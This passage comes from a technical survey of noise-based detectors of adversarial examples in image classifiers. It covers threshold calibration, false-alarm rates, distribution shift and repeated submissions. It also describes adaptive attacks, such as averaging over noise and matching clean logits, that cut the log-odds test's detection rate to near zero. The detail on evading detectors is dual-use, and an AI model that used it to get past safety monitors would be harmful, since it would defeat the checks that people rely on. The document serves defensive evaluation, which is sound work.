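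On ImageNet, each image undergoes 999 tests, one for each class other than the predicted one. If each test had a 1% false-alarm rate and the tests were independent, they would flag almost every clean image. Keeping the total false-alarm rate to 1% would require a rate of about 0.001% per test. Conformal calibration at that rate takes about 100,000 clean images for each predicted class, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class. The defender would also have to set 999,000 thresholds, one for each ordered pair of classes.

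One solution is to pool the scores from all pairs and estimate a single threshold, since standardisation gives each pair's scores the same mean and spread. This works only if the highest scores are about equally extreme for every pair. If clean pictures of cats occasionally produce very high scores for "dog", a common threshold will flag too many cats.

A simpler solution is to calibrate the highest score directly:

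M(x) = max over z ≠ y of ḡ_{y,z}(x)

The defender computes M for 999 clean images and uses the 990th smallest value as the threshold for all classes. The total false positive rate is then at most 1% on average, regardless of the number of classes or how their scores depend on each other. The same method works for a majority vote over ten noise sources. At least six sources exceed a threshold exactly when the sixth-highest of their ten scores does, so the defender can use that score in place of M.

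This guarantee covers all images together. With ten equally common classes, the test could flag 10% of the cats and no other images, yet still meet a 1% target. To prevent this, the defender can calibrate M separately for each predicted class. This requires at least 99 clean images per class, and preferably many more.

Combining different detectors raises the same problem. Yu and colleagues flag an input if any of three measurements exceeds its threshold, so the three false positive rates can add up. Wan and Yang instead require two detectors to agree. They calibrate only the first, and the second can only cancel alarms, so the guarantee still applies. The second detector removed 62% of the false alarms and raised the average number of missed attacks from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066, but it had to be trained on attacked images.

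### When attacks are rare

Even if a test has a low false positive rate, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose one input in a thousand is an attack, and the test detects 99% of attacks and flags 1% of clean inputs. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are attacks, and the test catches 990 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 clean inputs. So only about 9% of the 10,980 alarms are real.

The table shows the same calculation for other false positive rates. It keeps the detection rate at 99%, although a stricter threshold would normally lower it.

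| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 1% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% |

Yu and colleagues report results at false positive rates between 5% and 20%, and concede that the rate "remains relatively high". If attacks are as rare as in this example, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false at a 10% false positive rate.

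Verifying a very low false-alarm rate takes many clean images. If a detector flags none of 2,000 clean images, its true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. Wan and Yang counted 27 false alarms among 100,000 clean images, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.04%.

A defender who processes inputs in batches can limit the share of false alarms directly. Statisticians call the expected value of this share the false discovery rate. The defender first gives each input a conformal p-value:

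p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1)

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values of all m inputs in the batch and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the accepted false discovery rate. It flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this dependence as the main difficulty. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below q on average.

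The procedure needs many calibration images if attacks are rare. With 999 calibration images, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. To flag k inputs in a batch of 1,000 with q = 10%, the k-th smallest p-value must be at most 0.0001k, so the procedure flags either nothing or at least ten inputs. Flagging a single attack requires at least 9,999 calibration images.

### When clean inputs change

All these guarantees assume that new clean inputs resemble the calibration images. A new camera, poor lighting or stronger compression can break this assumption without any attack. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which concerns filters for phishing emails, bounds the resulting increase in the false positive rate using the total variation distance between the calibration distribution and the new clean distribution. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to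 any one set of inputs. If it is v, the false positive rate is at most α + v. For example, if 3% of the images start to come from a new camera and the test flags all of them, the false positive rate rises from 1% to almost 4%.

Yun and colleagues calibrated their detector on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with a target of 5% and then ran it on clean images that they had altered in five ways. They also recalibrated it on images with each alteration:

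| Alteration | False positive rate, old threshold | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

In a separate experiment, they added random noise to images and kept only those whose predicted label did not change. With noise of up to 8/255, the false positive rate hardly changed. With noise of up to 32/255, a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean images flagged 12% of these noisy images.

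Their detector does not add noise to its inputs, so a noise test could respond differently to the same alterations. A noise test's results also depend on the images. Kalita and Singh added weak Gaussian noise (s = 0.01) to clean images from four datasets and counted how often the label changed. It changed for about 2% of landscape and building photographs, 6% of CIFAR-10 images and 22% of retinal scans. A rule that flags every label change would therefore produce about ten times as many false alarms on the scans as on the landscapes and buildings.

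Recalibration restores the false positive rate, but it can raise or lower the detection rate. Wan and Yang applied detectors calibrated on ImageNet to other kinds of images, with a target false positive rate of 0.5%. Defend-CLIP measures how far an image's features drift as noise increases, while GeoLID uses the geometry of the features without adding noise.

| Detector and images | Detection / false positives, ImageNet threshold | After recalibration |
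|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP, food | 35% / 0% | 89% / 0.1% |
| Defend-CLIP, satellite images | 9% / 0% | 52% / 0.45% |
| GeoLID, satellite images | 84% / 57% | 29% / 0.2% |

The old threshold was much too high for Defend-CLIP, which raised no false alarms but missed most attacks. A defender who only watches for a surge of alarms would not notice this. The threshold was far too low for GeoLID, whose apparent success came mostly from flagging more than half of all inputs.

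The defender needs clean images from the new setting to recalibrate, and has to know that the setting has changed. The classifier's confidence may be a better warning of this than its response to small disturbances. Kalita and Singh tuned detectors of altered images on some types of alteration and tested them on others. A detector based on the highest softmax value reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94 (chance is 0.5), while one based on the share of disturbed copies that keep their label reached 0.76.

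The old threshold remains invalid after a warning. For lasting changes in the inputs, *ConformalGuard* recommends methods that give more weight to calibration inputs resembling the new ones, calibrate groups of inputs separately, or adjust the threshold over time. Detectors of attempts to bypass a language model's safeguards have the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts can give a very different false positive rate on real users' prompts.

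### Submitting the same input again

If the test draws fresh noise each time, an input near the threshold can fail once and pass the next time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the resulting advantage for attackers the "Nag Factor". If an attacked input passes with probability r, the chance that it passes at least once in N attempts is

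1 − (1 − r)^N

For the earlier Carlini-Wagner example, r was 29% with one noisy copy, so an attacker who makes five attempts has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. With 16 copies, r was about 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts still has a 63% chance. The attacker can do this without knowing anything about the detector.

Using the same noise for every input removes the problem, because each image then always gets the same score. Lucas and colleagues tried this on Cohen and colleagues' majority-vote classifier. Against PGD, fixed and fresh noise were about equally robust with five or more noisy copies. In another defence, which adds noise and then removes it with a generative model, using a single fixed noise pattern reduced accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%. Alternating between three patterns restored it.

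The defender should not derive the noise from the image itself, for example by using the file's contents as the random seed, because an attacker could then get a new draw by changing one pixel slightly. If fixed noise leaks, an attacker can optimise against those exact draws. A defender who prefers fresh noise can use more copies and limit how often a user may submit nearly identical images.

### Rejecting, correcting or referring a flagged input

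Rejecting flagged inputs reduces the number of clean images that the system handles correctly. Yun and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a one-step gradient attack. They count a rejected attack as a success and a rejected clean image as a failure:

| False positive rate | Success on clean images | Success on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 92.5% | 25.8% |
| 1% | 91.8% | 71.4% |
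| 5% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 97.3% |

If one input in a thousand is an attack, the system is right 92.4% of the time without the detector and 91.8% with it, even at the detector's lowest false positive rate. The detector improves overall accuracy only if more than about 1.6% of inputs are attacks. This comparison treats all errors as equally bad, but a successful attack usually does more harm than a wrongly rejected photograph. In the earlier example with one attack per thousand inputs, the test raises about ten false alarms for each attack it catches, so it is worth using if a successful attack would do more harm than ten false alarms.

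If the attack rate is unknown, Yun and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that gives the highest product of the two success rates. Overall accuracy is at least this product, whatever the attack rate. Here this gives a false positive rate of 10%, which would be a poor choice for a system that is rarely attacked.

Correcting the label keeps the system running, but it lowers accuracy on clean images if the false positive rate is high. With the looser 5% limit, the test flagged 4.5% of clean images on Roth and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, and accuracy on clean images fell from 96.2% to 91.7%. The corrector gave a wrong label to almost every clean image the test flagged. With the stricter limit, the test flagged only 0.2% of clean images, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Correction is reasonable if false alarms are very rare or if the system must give an answer.

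A person can usually label a flagged image correctly, since the attacker's changes are too small to mislead people. But they may be unable to tell whether the image was attacked, because ordinary classifier errors look the same. It therefore makes more sense to ask reviewers what an image shows than whether it is an attack. The main drawback is time, since the 10,980 alarms per million inputs would take about 92 hours to review at 30 seconds each.

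Reviews can also help keep the threshold up to date. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a system that flags unusual inputs and has people check every flagged input and a small random share of the rest. The system uses their answers to estimate the rate at which it misses unusual inputs, which the paper calls false positives, and adjusts the threshold to keep a cautious estimate of this rate within a limit. *ASAT* (2025) updates the scoring function as well as the threshold, but leaves changes such as noise and resolution to future work.

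Random checks would reveal little about missed attacks when attacks are rare. In the example, the test misses ten attacks per million inputs. Checking a random 1% of the inputs that pass would take almost 9,900 reviews and have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding any of those attacks.

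## Testing against attackers who do not know the detector

The simplest test of a detector uses attacks aimed only at the classifier. If the detector misses most of them, an attacker can get past it without trying to evade it. Catching them shows that the detector works against attackers who use standard tools, but it may still fail against one who tries to evade it.

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the classifier, the attack, its budget and the false positive rate. The rate also depends on which attacked images are counted. Huang and colleagues count only those that fooled the classifier, which makes sense because a failed attack does no harm.

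### Detection and correction against PGD

Roth and colleagues ran 20-step PGD against eight networks, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The last column gives the accuracy on attacked images after their logistic corrector relabelled the flagged ones. They measured this accuracy only on CIFAR-10 to save computing time.

| Network | Accuracy under attack, no defence | False positive rate | Detection rate | Accuracy under attack, corrected |
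|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: WideResNet | 2.6% | 0.2% | 99.1% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10: 7 layers | 3.9% | 0.8% | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10: 4 layers | 14.5% | 1.4% | 93.8% | 67.6% |
| ImageNet: Inception v3 | 7.2% | 1.9% | 99.6% | |
| ImageNet: ResNet-101 | 7.2% | 0.8% | 99.8% | |
| ImageNet: ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 0.6% | 99.8% | |
| ImageNet: VGG-11 | 5.7% | 0.5% | 99.9% | |
| ImageNet: VGG-16 | 6.1% | 0.3% | 99.9% | |

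On all three CIFAR-10 networks, correction brought accuracy on attacked images to within six percentage points of the original accuracy on clean images. The 4-layer network's corrected accuracy is low, but the network classifies only 73.5% of clean images correctly.

The detection rate was nearly constant from 10 PGD steps to 1,000. Roth and colleagues also weakened the attack by keeping only a random share of its pixel changes. These weaker attacks were harder to detect but fooled the classifier less often, so the corrected accuracy stayed roughly the same.

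They compare these results with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. An adversarially trained WideResNet classified 55.2% of PGD images correctly, compared with 92.7% for the corrected WideResNet. The adversarially trained network was also less accurate on clean images, at 87.3%. The comparison favours the detector because PGD targeted the adversarially trained network's entire defence but ignored the noise test and the corrector. Corrected accuracy is much lower when the attacker takes the noise into account.

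### Unfamiliar attacks

Roth and colleagues also tested the 7-layer network on two L2 attacks that they had not used to train the corrector:

| Attack | False positive rate | Detection rate | Accuracy under attack, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (L2) | 1.0% | 96.1% | 92.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 4.8% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

The test caught 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, close to the 95.0% for ordinary PGD, but it flagged six times as many clean images in doing so. With a 1% limit on flagged clean images, it would presumably have caught fewer. This fits the earlier worked example of a Carlini-Wagner attack, whose log-odds score was only just above the threshold.

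Feature squeezing has the opposite strength. Roth and colleagues compare their results with those that Xu and colleagues had published for their best combinations of squeezers:

| Attack | Feature squeezing | Log-odds test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 55% at under 5% false positives | 99% at under 1% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 100% at under 5% | 91.6% at 4.8% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 64% at 5% | 99% at 1% |

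The two detectors ran on different networks, so some of the difference may come from the classifiers. The pattern is still plausible, because squeezing can erase the small changes that a Carlini-Wagner attack makes but not the larger ones that PGD makes.

Huang and colleagues compared detectors on the same classifiers, a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-101 for ImageNet. Their own detector takes quantiles of the changes in confidence caused by noise and feeds them to a support vector machine. They also tested SafetyNet, which relies on the classifier's internals. The table gives AUROCs for classifiers that were not retrained on noisy images. BIM is the basic iterative method, an attack closely related to PGD.

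| Data and attack | SafetyNet | Feature squeezing | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 0.814 | 0.897 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 0.814 | 0.898 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.820 | 0.916 | 0.957 |
| ImageNet, BIM | 0.656 | 0.461 | 0.919 |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 0.423 | 0.898 | 0.910 |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 0.685 | 0.827 | 0.869 |

Noise did better than squeezing in every row, although Huang and colleagues used a single squeezer for each dataset instead of a combination. On MNIST, both methods had an AUROC above 0.98 for all three attacks.

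Their attacks on CIFAR-10 were very small. The L∞ attacks had a budget of 0.001, about a thirtieth of 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An image that such a small change can push into another class was probably already near the decision boundary, so a detector might have caught it from its logit margin alone, without adding noise.

They also derive how large an attack the noise can undo. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance δ from the attacked image. One noise draw crosses it with probability 1 − Φ(δ/s), and at least one of m draws crosses it with probability

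1 − Φ(δ/s)^m

With 50 draws and s = 0.05, this probability is about 68% at δ = 0.10 and falls quickly as δ increases. In their experiments, detection remained effective up to an attack length of about 0.1, then declined steadily. An L∞ attack of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74. The log-odds test works at that size because the boundary around PGD examples is curved, which this derivation does not account for.

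Adversarial examples that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence were also harder to detect. The Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.73. Tuning the attack to reach 0.97 lowered the detection rate of a detector trained on BIM examples from 95% to 83.7%, at a threshold set for 5% false positives. An attacker can make this change by raising the attack's confidence parameter, κ, without knowing that a detector exists.

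A detector that covers parts of the image instead of adding noise had a similar weakness. It measures the average entropy of the softmax output, which is low when the classifier is confident. In *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, examples from PGD and three other iterative attacks scored close to clean images, while examples from the other five attacks differed more. A single average over many attacks would hide this weakness, which matters because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

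### Attackers without the classifier's weights

An attacker who lacks the classifier's weights can attack a substitute network instead. Huang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with two substitutes. Their detector caught at least 96% of the successful attacks of six types, at a 5% false positive rate. Against JSMA, an attack that changes a few selected pixels, it caught 79% with one substitute and 52% with the other. Feature squeezing, another detection method, caught between 36% and 57% across all the attacks.

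*Beware the Black-Box* gives the attacker more access. Its stronger attacker has some or all of the training images and can query the defended system, which returns only a label or an alarm. The attacker relabels the training images with the labels the system returns, discards the images that raise an alarm, and trains the substitute on the rest. The substitute therefore learns from the defended system, although the attacker never sees the noise statistic. A weaker attacker has the training data and its original labels but cannot query the system.

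The table shows results for the stronger attacker, who has all the training data and uses an iterative attack with momentum. An attack fails if the system gives the right label or raises an alarm.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fail without a defence | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Attacks that fail with the log-odds test | 57.8% | 13.5% |
| Accuracy on clean images without a defence | 92.8% | 93.6% |
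| Accuracy on clean images with the test | 71.4% | 75.5% |

The gain of 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 was the second largest among the nine defences in the study. The largest, 66.7 points, came from a defence that raises an alarm when several differently trained classifiers disagree. Averaged over attackers with between 1% and 100% of the training data, the log-odds test gained 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST.

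False alarms could explain much of the gain on CIFAR-10. If they caused the whole loss of clean accuracy, the test flagged about 23% of the clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Flagging 23% of all images at random would stop about 17 otherwise successful attacks for every 100 attempted, which is more than half of the gain. On Fashion-MNIST, random flagging at the corresponding rate would also have gained about 17 points, far more than the test did.

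The implementation may partly explain the poor result, since Roth and colleagues lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy on their best network. In the reimplementation, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.3% at a nominal false positive rate of 1% and rose to 99.3% at a nominal rate of 80%. Raising the actual false positive rate would lower clean accuracy, so the thresholds cannot have produced the rates they were labelled with. The study is better evidence of how hard the test is to calibrate than of how well a properly calibrated test resists such attackers.

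### When noise can flip a label

None of these studies reports how many attacks the classifier's own confidence would have revealed. Kalita and Singh make this comparison. They start from the inequality given earlier, by which a label can flip only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits.

Suppose noise changes the logit of each class k by d_k, and the label flips from y to z. The new logit of z is then at least as high as the new logit of y:

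f_z(x) + d_z ≥ f_y(x) + d_y

Rearranging gives d_z − d_y ≥ f_y(x) − f_z(x). The right-hand side is at least the logit margin, because the margin is the gap between y and its closest competitor. The difference d_z − d_y also has an upper limit:

(d_z − d_y)² = 2d_z² + 2d_y² − (d_z + d_y)² ≤ 2(d_z² + d_y²) ≤ 2‖d‖²

Taking the square root and combining the two results gives the inequality. The constant √2 cannot be smaller, because if the logit of y falls by 1, the logit of z rises by 1 and the others stay the same, then ‖d‖ is √2 and the noise is just large enough to erase a margin of 2.

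One run of the classifier already gives the margin. Adding noise to the image can therefore add information about whether the label is right only if the noise changes the logits differently for right and wrong predictions that started with the same logits.

Kalita and Singh tested whether the size of the logit change separates right predictions from wrong ones on clean images. They did 84 runs, using networks pretrained on ImageNet with a new last layer. In each run, they sorted the images into ten groups by margin and measured the separation within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance.

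The inequality also lets a defender predict, without disturbing the image, which labels will stay the same under a mild disturbance. The defender measures √2 · ‖d‖ on calibration images, takes a conformal threshold, and certifies any new image whose margin exceeds it. With a permitted error rate of 5%, this certified 23% of images, and 0.02% of all images were certified but changed label anyway. Certified predictions were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest. The guarantee does not cover attacked images, and the method does not protect against PGD, which can give a wrong label a large margin.

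### Finding ordinary mistakes

Consistency was worse than plain confidence at finding the classifier's mistakes on clean images. The consistency score combines the share of labels kept with the change in the highest softmax value. The six operations are rotation, brightness, contrast, blur, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise with s = 0.01. The table gives the AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones:

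| Networks | Highest softmax value | Consistency score | Share of labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional, new last layer | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Pretrained transformers, new last layer | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

The consistency score took seven runs per image instead of one and was 8 to 15 times slower. When a model already used confidence and margin, adding the share of labels kept raised its AUROC by only 0.001. That share was no better than chance for predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, where a second check would be most useful.

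Extra runs did help when Kalita and Singh averaged the predictions instead of measuring how much those predictions differed. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image reached an AUROC of 0.939.

A stable prediction can easily be wrong. On retinal scans, the networks were right only 57% to 66% of the time, yet more than 91% of their labels stayed the same under the disturbances. This was partly because some diseases were rare in the training data but common in the test data, so the networks consistently misclassified them. Adjusting for class frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy.

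Consistency was more useful on images with heavy noise, where the networks were far too confident. On four types of noise, its AUROC for detecting mistakes was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin's. Blurring was the most useful single operation because it removes some of the noise. Adding the consistency features to the confidence features helped much less when Kalita and Singh fitted the combined model without examples of noisy images.

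### Finding attacks with noise or with confidence

PGD also makes confidence misleading, and Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that consistency would do better against it. They used 10-step PGD to attack 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each score separated clean from attacked images. The table shows the AUROC at three attack budgets, but they did not report detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. Each value in the second row is one minus the corresponding value in the first.

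| What the detector flags | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| High confidence | 0.630 | 0.895 | 0.977 |
| Low consistency, all six operations | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Low consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Large movement of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

In the main result, consistency scored 0.83 and confidence scored 0.37 at a budget of 2/255. Consistency beat confidence in all 42 runs at every budget.

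That comparison assumes that the defender flags low confidence. An AUROC of 0.023 means that an attacked image almost always has higher confidence than a clean one, so a defender who flagged high confidence instead would reach 0.977. Flagging high confidence needs no extra runs and beats the consistency score at 4/255 and 8/255. The consistency score does better at 2/255, where PGD cannot raise the confidence as much.

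Noise also contributes little to the 0.83 figure. Noise alone reached only 0.583 at 2/255, and at 8/255 attacked images were much more stable under noise than clean ones. This noise was weak, about a third of the maximum length of an 8/255 attack, and the score uses softmax values, which saturate. The log-odds test avoids saturation and typically uses stronger noise, so these results don't show that it would fail. Feature movement doesn't saturate either, which may be why it did so well.

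A defender should therefore compare any noise test with a test that uses the confidence from a single run, on the same images and at the same false positive rate. The comparison should include a rule that flags unusually high confidence, which PGD tends to produce, and one that flags unusually low confidence, which the Carlini-Wagner attack tends to produce. The logit margin is a better measure of confidence than the highest softmax value because many clean images also have a softmax value near 1. Yu and colleagues combine their noise test with a measure of distance to the decision boundary for a similar reason.

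If a rule that uses only the margin catches as many attacks as the noise test, the noisy copies add computation without catching more attacks. Roth and colleagues compared the log-odds test with other detectors but not with such a rule, so confidence alone may account for some of their 99.1% detection rate.

### What evasion cost the attacker

Kalita and Singh also attacked their own detector. Let t be the true class, y' the class that the network predicts for the attacked image x', and T one of the six operations. The attack maximises

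−log p_t(x') − λ · average over T of [−log p_{y'}(T(x')) + |max_k p_k(T(x')) − max_k p_k(x')|]

The first term pushes the image away from its true class. The second penalises predictions that change when the image is disturbed, and λ sets its weight. The attacker draws separate noise from the defender's. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so the attack computes gradients as if compression left the image unchanged. The table shows the results for four networks with 20 steps:

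| Budget | λ | Attacks that change the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With λ = 5, the attacked images were more stable than clean ones, but more than 90% of them no longer fooled the network. The AUROC of 0.05 therefore mostly describes failed attacks. Among the attacked images at this setting, those the network misclassified were still less stable than those it classified correctly, with an AUROC of 0.82. The rows with λ = 1 matter more to a defender. At 8/255, the attacker lost 14% of the attacks but reduced the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67.

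The formula may have made evasion look harder than it is. At the start of the attack, the network usually predicts the true class, so y' equals t. The second term then favours keeping the disturbed copies in the true class, and with λ = 5 it can outweigh the push away from that class. An attacker could avoid this conflict by choosing a wrong class in advance and pushing both the image and its disturbed copies towards it. Kalita and Singh tested only this formula and do not claim that their detector is robust.

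Huang and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. They first averaged the attack's gradient over noisy copies and concluded that this did not help the attacker. The detection rate for BIM rose from 91.2% to 96.7% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 99.6% to 94.0% on MNIST. For DeepFool on CIFAR-10, it fell from 99.8% to 94.4%.

They then added the detector's output to the Carlini-Wagner objective, on MNIST only. The detector has no simple gradient, so they estimated one by changing each pixel slightly and measuring how the output changed. Random variation in the output made these estimates unreliable, and the detector still caught 95.6% of the attacks. An attacker could reduce that variation by averaging over more noise draws, or replace the detector's output with a smoother objective that has a usable gradient.

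## Testing the log-odds test against attackers who know it

An attacker who knows about the detector needs an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Roth and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on their own test and concluded that the test held up well. Within about a year, two other groups had reduced its detection rate to almost zero.

### The first adaptive test

Roth and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who knows the noise distribution but can't predict the noise itself would want a change to the image that works well on average. Their version of PGD therefore averaged the loss at each step over 100 noisy copies of the image, using the same kind of noise as the detector. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the last column gives the accuracy of adversarially trained versions of the same networks under ordinary PGD.

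| Network | False positive rate | Detection rate | Accuracy under attack, corrected | Adversarial training instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 4.5% | 71.4% | 56.0% | 55.2% |
| 7 layers | 2.8% | 75.5% | 56.6% | 44.4% |
| 4 layers | 4.1% | 81.3% | 56.5% | 40.4% |

If these figures were right, the log-odds test would be at least as good as adversarial training on all three networks, and it would reduce accuracy on clean images by less.

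Averaging over the randomness came from Carlini and Wagner, who had used it on CIFAR-10 to get 98% of their attacks past a detector that randomly switches off parts of the network. Only 28.6% got past the log-odds test on the WideResNet, which Roth and colleagues took as a sign of strength. But an attack that suits one detector may not suit another. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences, including the log-odds test, and found that papers commonly reuse an earlier adaptive attack without changing it to fit the new defence.

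### Why averaging over noise was not enough

Averaging PGD over noise makes the wrong label more stable but leaves the classifier's confidence before noise abnormally high. The table shows how this affects the score in the earlier example of a dog that the classifier labels "cat". The change is the sum of the two columns before it. The numbers are invented, and the threshold is 3.

| Image | Confidence in "cat" over "dog" | Log-odds of "dog" with noise | Change | Score |
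|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 2 | −1.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dog, ordinary PGD | 9 | −1 | 8 | 15.6 |
| Dog, PGD averaged over noise | 9 | −5 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Dog, normal confidence only | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Dog, both normal | 2 | −1.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the third row, the wrong label is very stable. The classifier favours "cat" by 5 on the noisy copies, more than it does on a real cat. The test still flags the image because noise lowered that margin from 9 to 5.

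Tramèr and colleagues call a loss "consistent" if a higher loss always means a stronger attack. The loss in this attack was inconsistent because the attack could keep improving it by raising the confidence, which made an alarm more likely. Roth and colleagues also tried to attack the test statistic directly, but this worked less well than averaging over noise.

*Are Odds Really Odd?* provides good evidence for this explanation. Hosseini and colleagues ran three attacks on a ResNet-56 with a budget of 8/255. The first ignored the noise, the second averaged over it, and the third matched the logits of clean images. Each cell gives the detection rate of the fixed rule, followed by that of their trained detector, at a 5% false positive rate:

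| Noise strength s | Ordinary attack | Averaged over noise | Matched logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 55.4% / 99.4% | 51.8% / 99.6% | 0.9% / 0.0% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% / 100% | 48.8% / 93.5% | 2.2% / 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.4% / 99.7% | 69.2% / 81.6% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| 5 | 98.6% / 99.0% | 88.2% / 92.0% | 0.0% / 0.1% |

At s = 5, the score depends almost entirely on the confidence before noise. The fixed rule still caught 88.2% of the attacks that averaged over noise, so their confidence must have been abnormal. Once the attack also matched normal confidence, the rule caught none.

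Averaging over noise was a stronger attack than Roth and colleagues' results suggest. With s = 0.05 and a false positive rate of 1%, it cut the fixed rule's detection rate from 96.6% to 3.6%.

### Matching the logits of clean images

Since the log-odds test uses only the logits of the image and the average logits of its noisy copies, Hosseini and colleagues averaged both over clean images of each class. They then looked for adversarial examples whose logits, with and without noise, were close to the averages for the wrong class. More than 99% of these examples fooled the classifier, and at a 5% false positive rate neither detector caught more than 2.2% of them at any noise level.

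At these detection rates, the detectors flagged attacked images less often than clean ones. This is probably because clean images vary around the average for their class, and some are unusual enough to raise an alarm. The attacked images were all close to the average.

Tramèr and colleagues independently developed a similar attack and ran it on Roth and colleagues' released code, with a wide ResNet and the same budget. Their first version matched the attacked image's logits to those of a clean image from another class and did not account for the noise, but it always fooled the classifier. Using one noise source, the test caught 17% of the attacks, and using ten it caught 10%, compared with the 71.4% that Roth and colleagues reported.

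This version gave the images normal confidence but did nothing to stabilise them, as in the fourth row of the invented example. Normal confidence alone defeated the test in most cases, whereas stability alone had done so in fewer than a third. When Tramèr and colleagues also matched the logits under noise, the detection rate fell to 0%.

They sent their findings to the teams behind all 13 defences. One team did not reply, and the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

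### Retraining the detector

A defender could respond by training a detector on the new adversarial examples. Hosseini and colleagues did this with their small neural network, which takes the same 20 numbers as the fixed rule. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 62.7% of the examples with matched logits. It may have learned that these images were too close to the average, but the researchers did not check this.

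They then adapted the attack to the retrained detector, and the detection rate fell to 1.7%. Next, they repeated the cycle 25 times, each time attacking the current detector and training it further on 1,000 new adversarial examples and 1,000 clean images. The table shows how both detectors did against the earlier attack and against a new attack aimed at the finished detector:

| Detector | False positive rate | Earlier attack | New attack |
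|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained once | 1% | 26.6% | 0.4% |
| Retrained once | 5% | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Retrained 25 times | 1% | 49.4% | 0.6% |
| Retrained 25 times | 5% | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Retraining improved detection of the earlier attack but hardly helped against the new one. Reporting only the 83.1% figure would have made retraining look successful.

If an attacked image produces the same 20 numbers as some clean image, a detector that uses only those numbers can't distinguish the two, however it is trained. It can flag the attacked image only by flagging the clean one too.

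Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their experiments support this only for one ordinary network and one dataset, with a detector that had two hidden layers of 100 units. The conclusion depends on how easily an attacker can control the logits, which varies between classifiers.

### Secret noise

An attacker cannot know which noise the defender will draw, but can still optimise the average result over many draws. *DIGN* (2026) notes this about a defence that adds fresh noise each time it classifies an image. Both groups attacked the log-odds test this way.

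Keeping the noise secret gives especially little protection here because averaging over many draws, which makes the test accurate, also makes its score predictable. In the earlier example, the sampling error with 256 copies was 0.04. An attacker who runs the test with different noise would get a score that typically differs from the defender's by only about 0.06.

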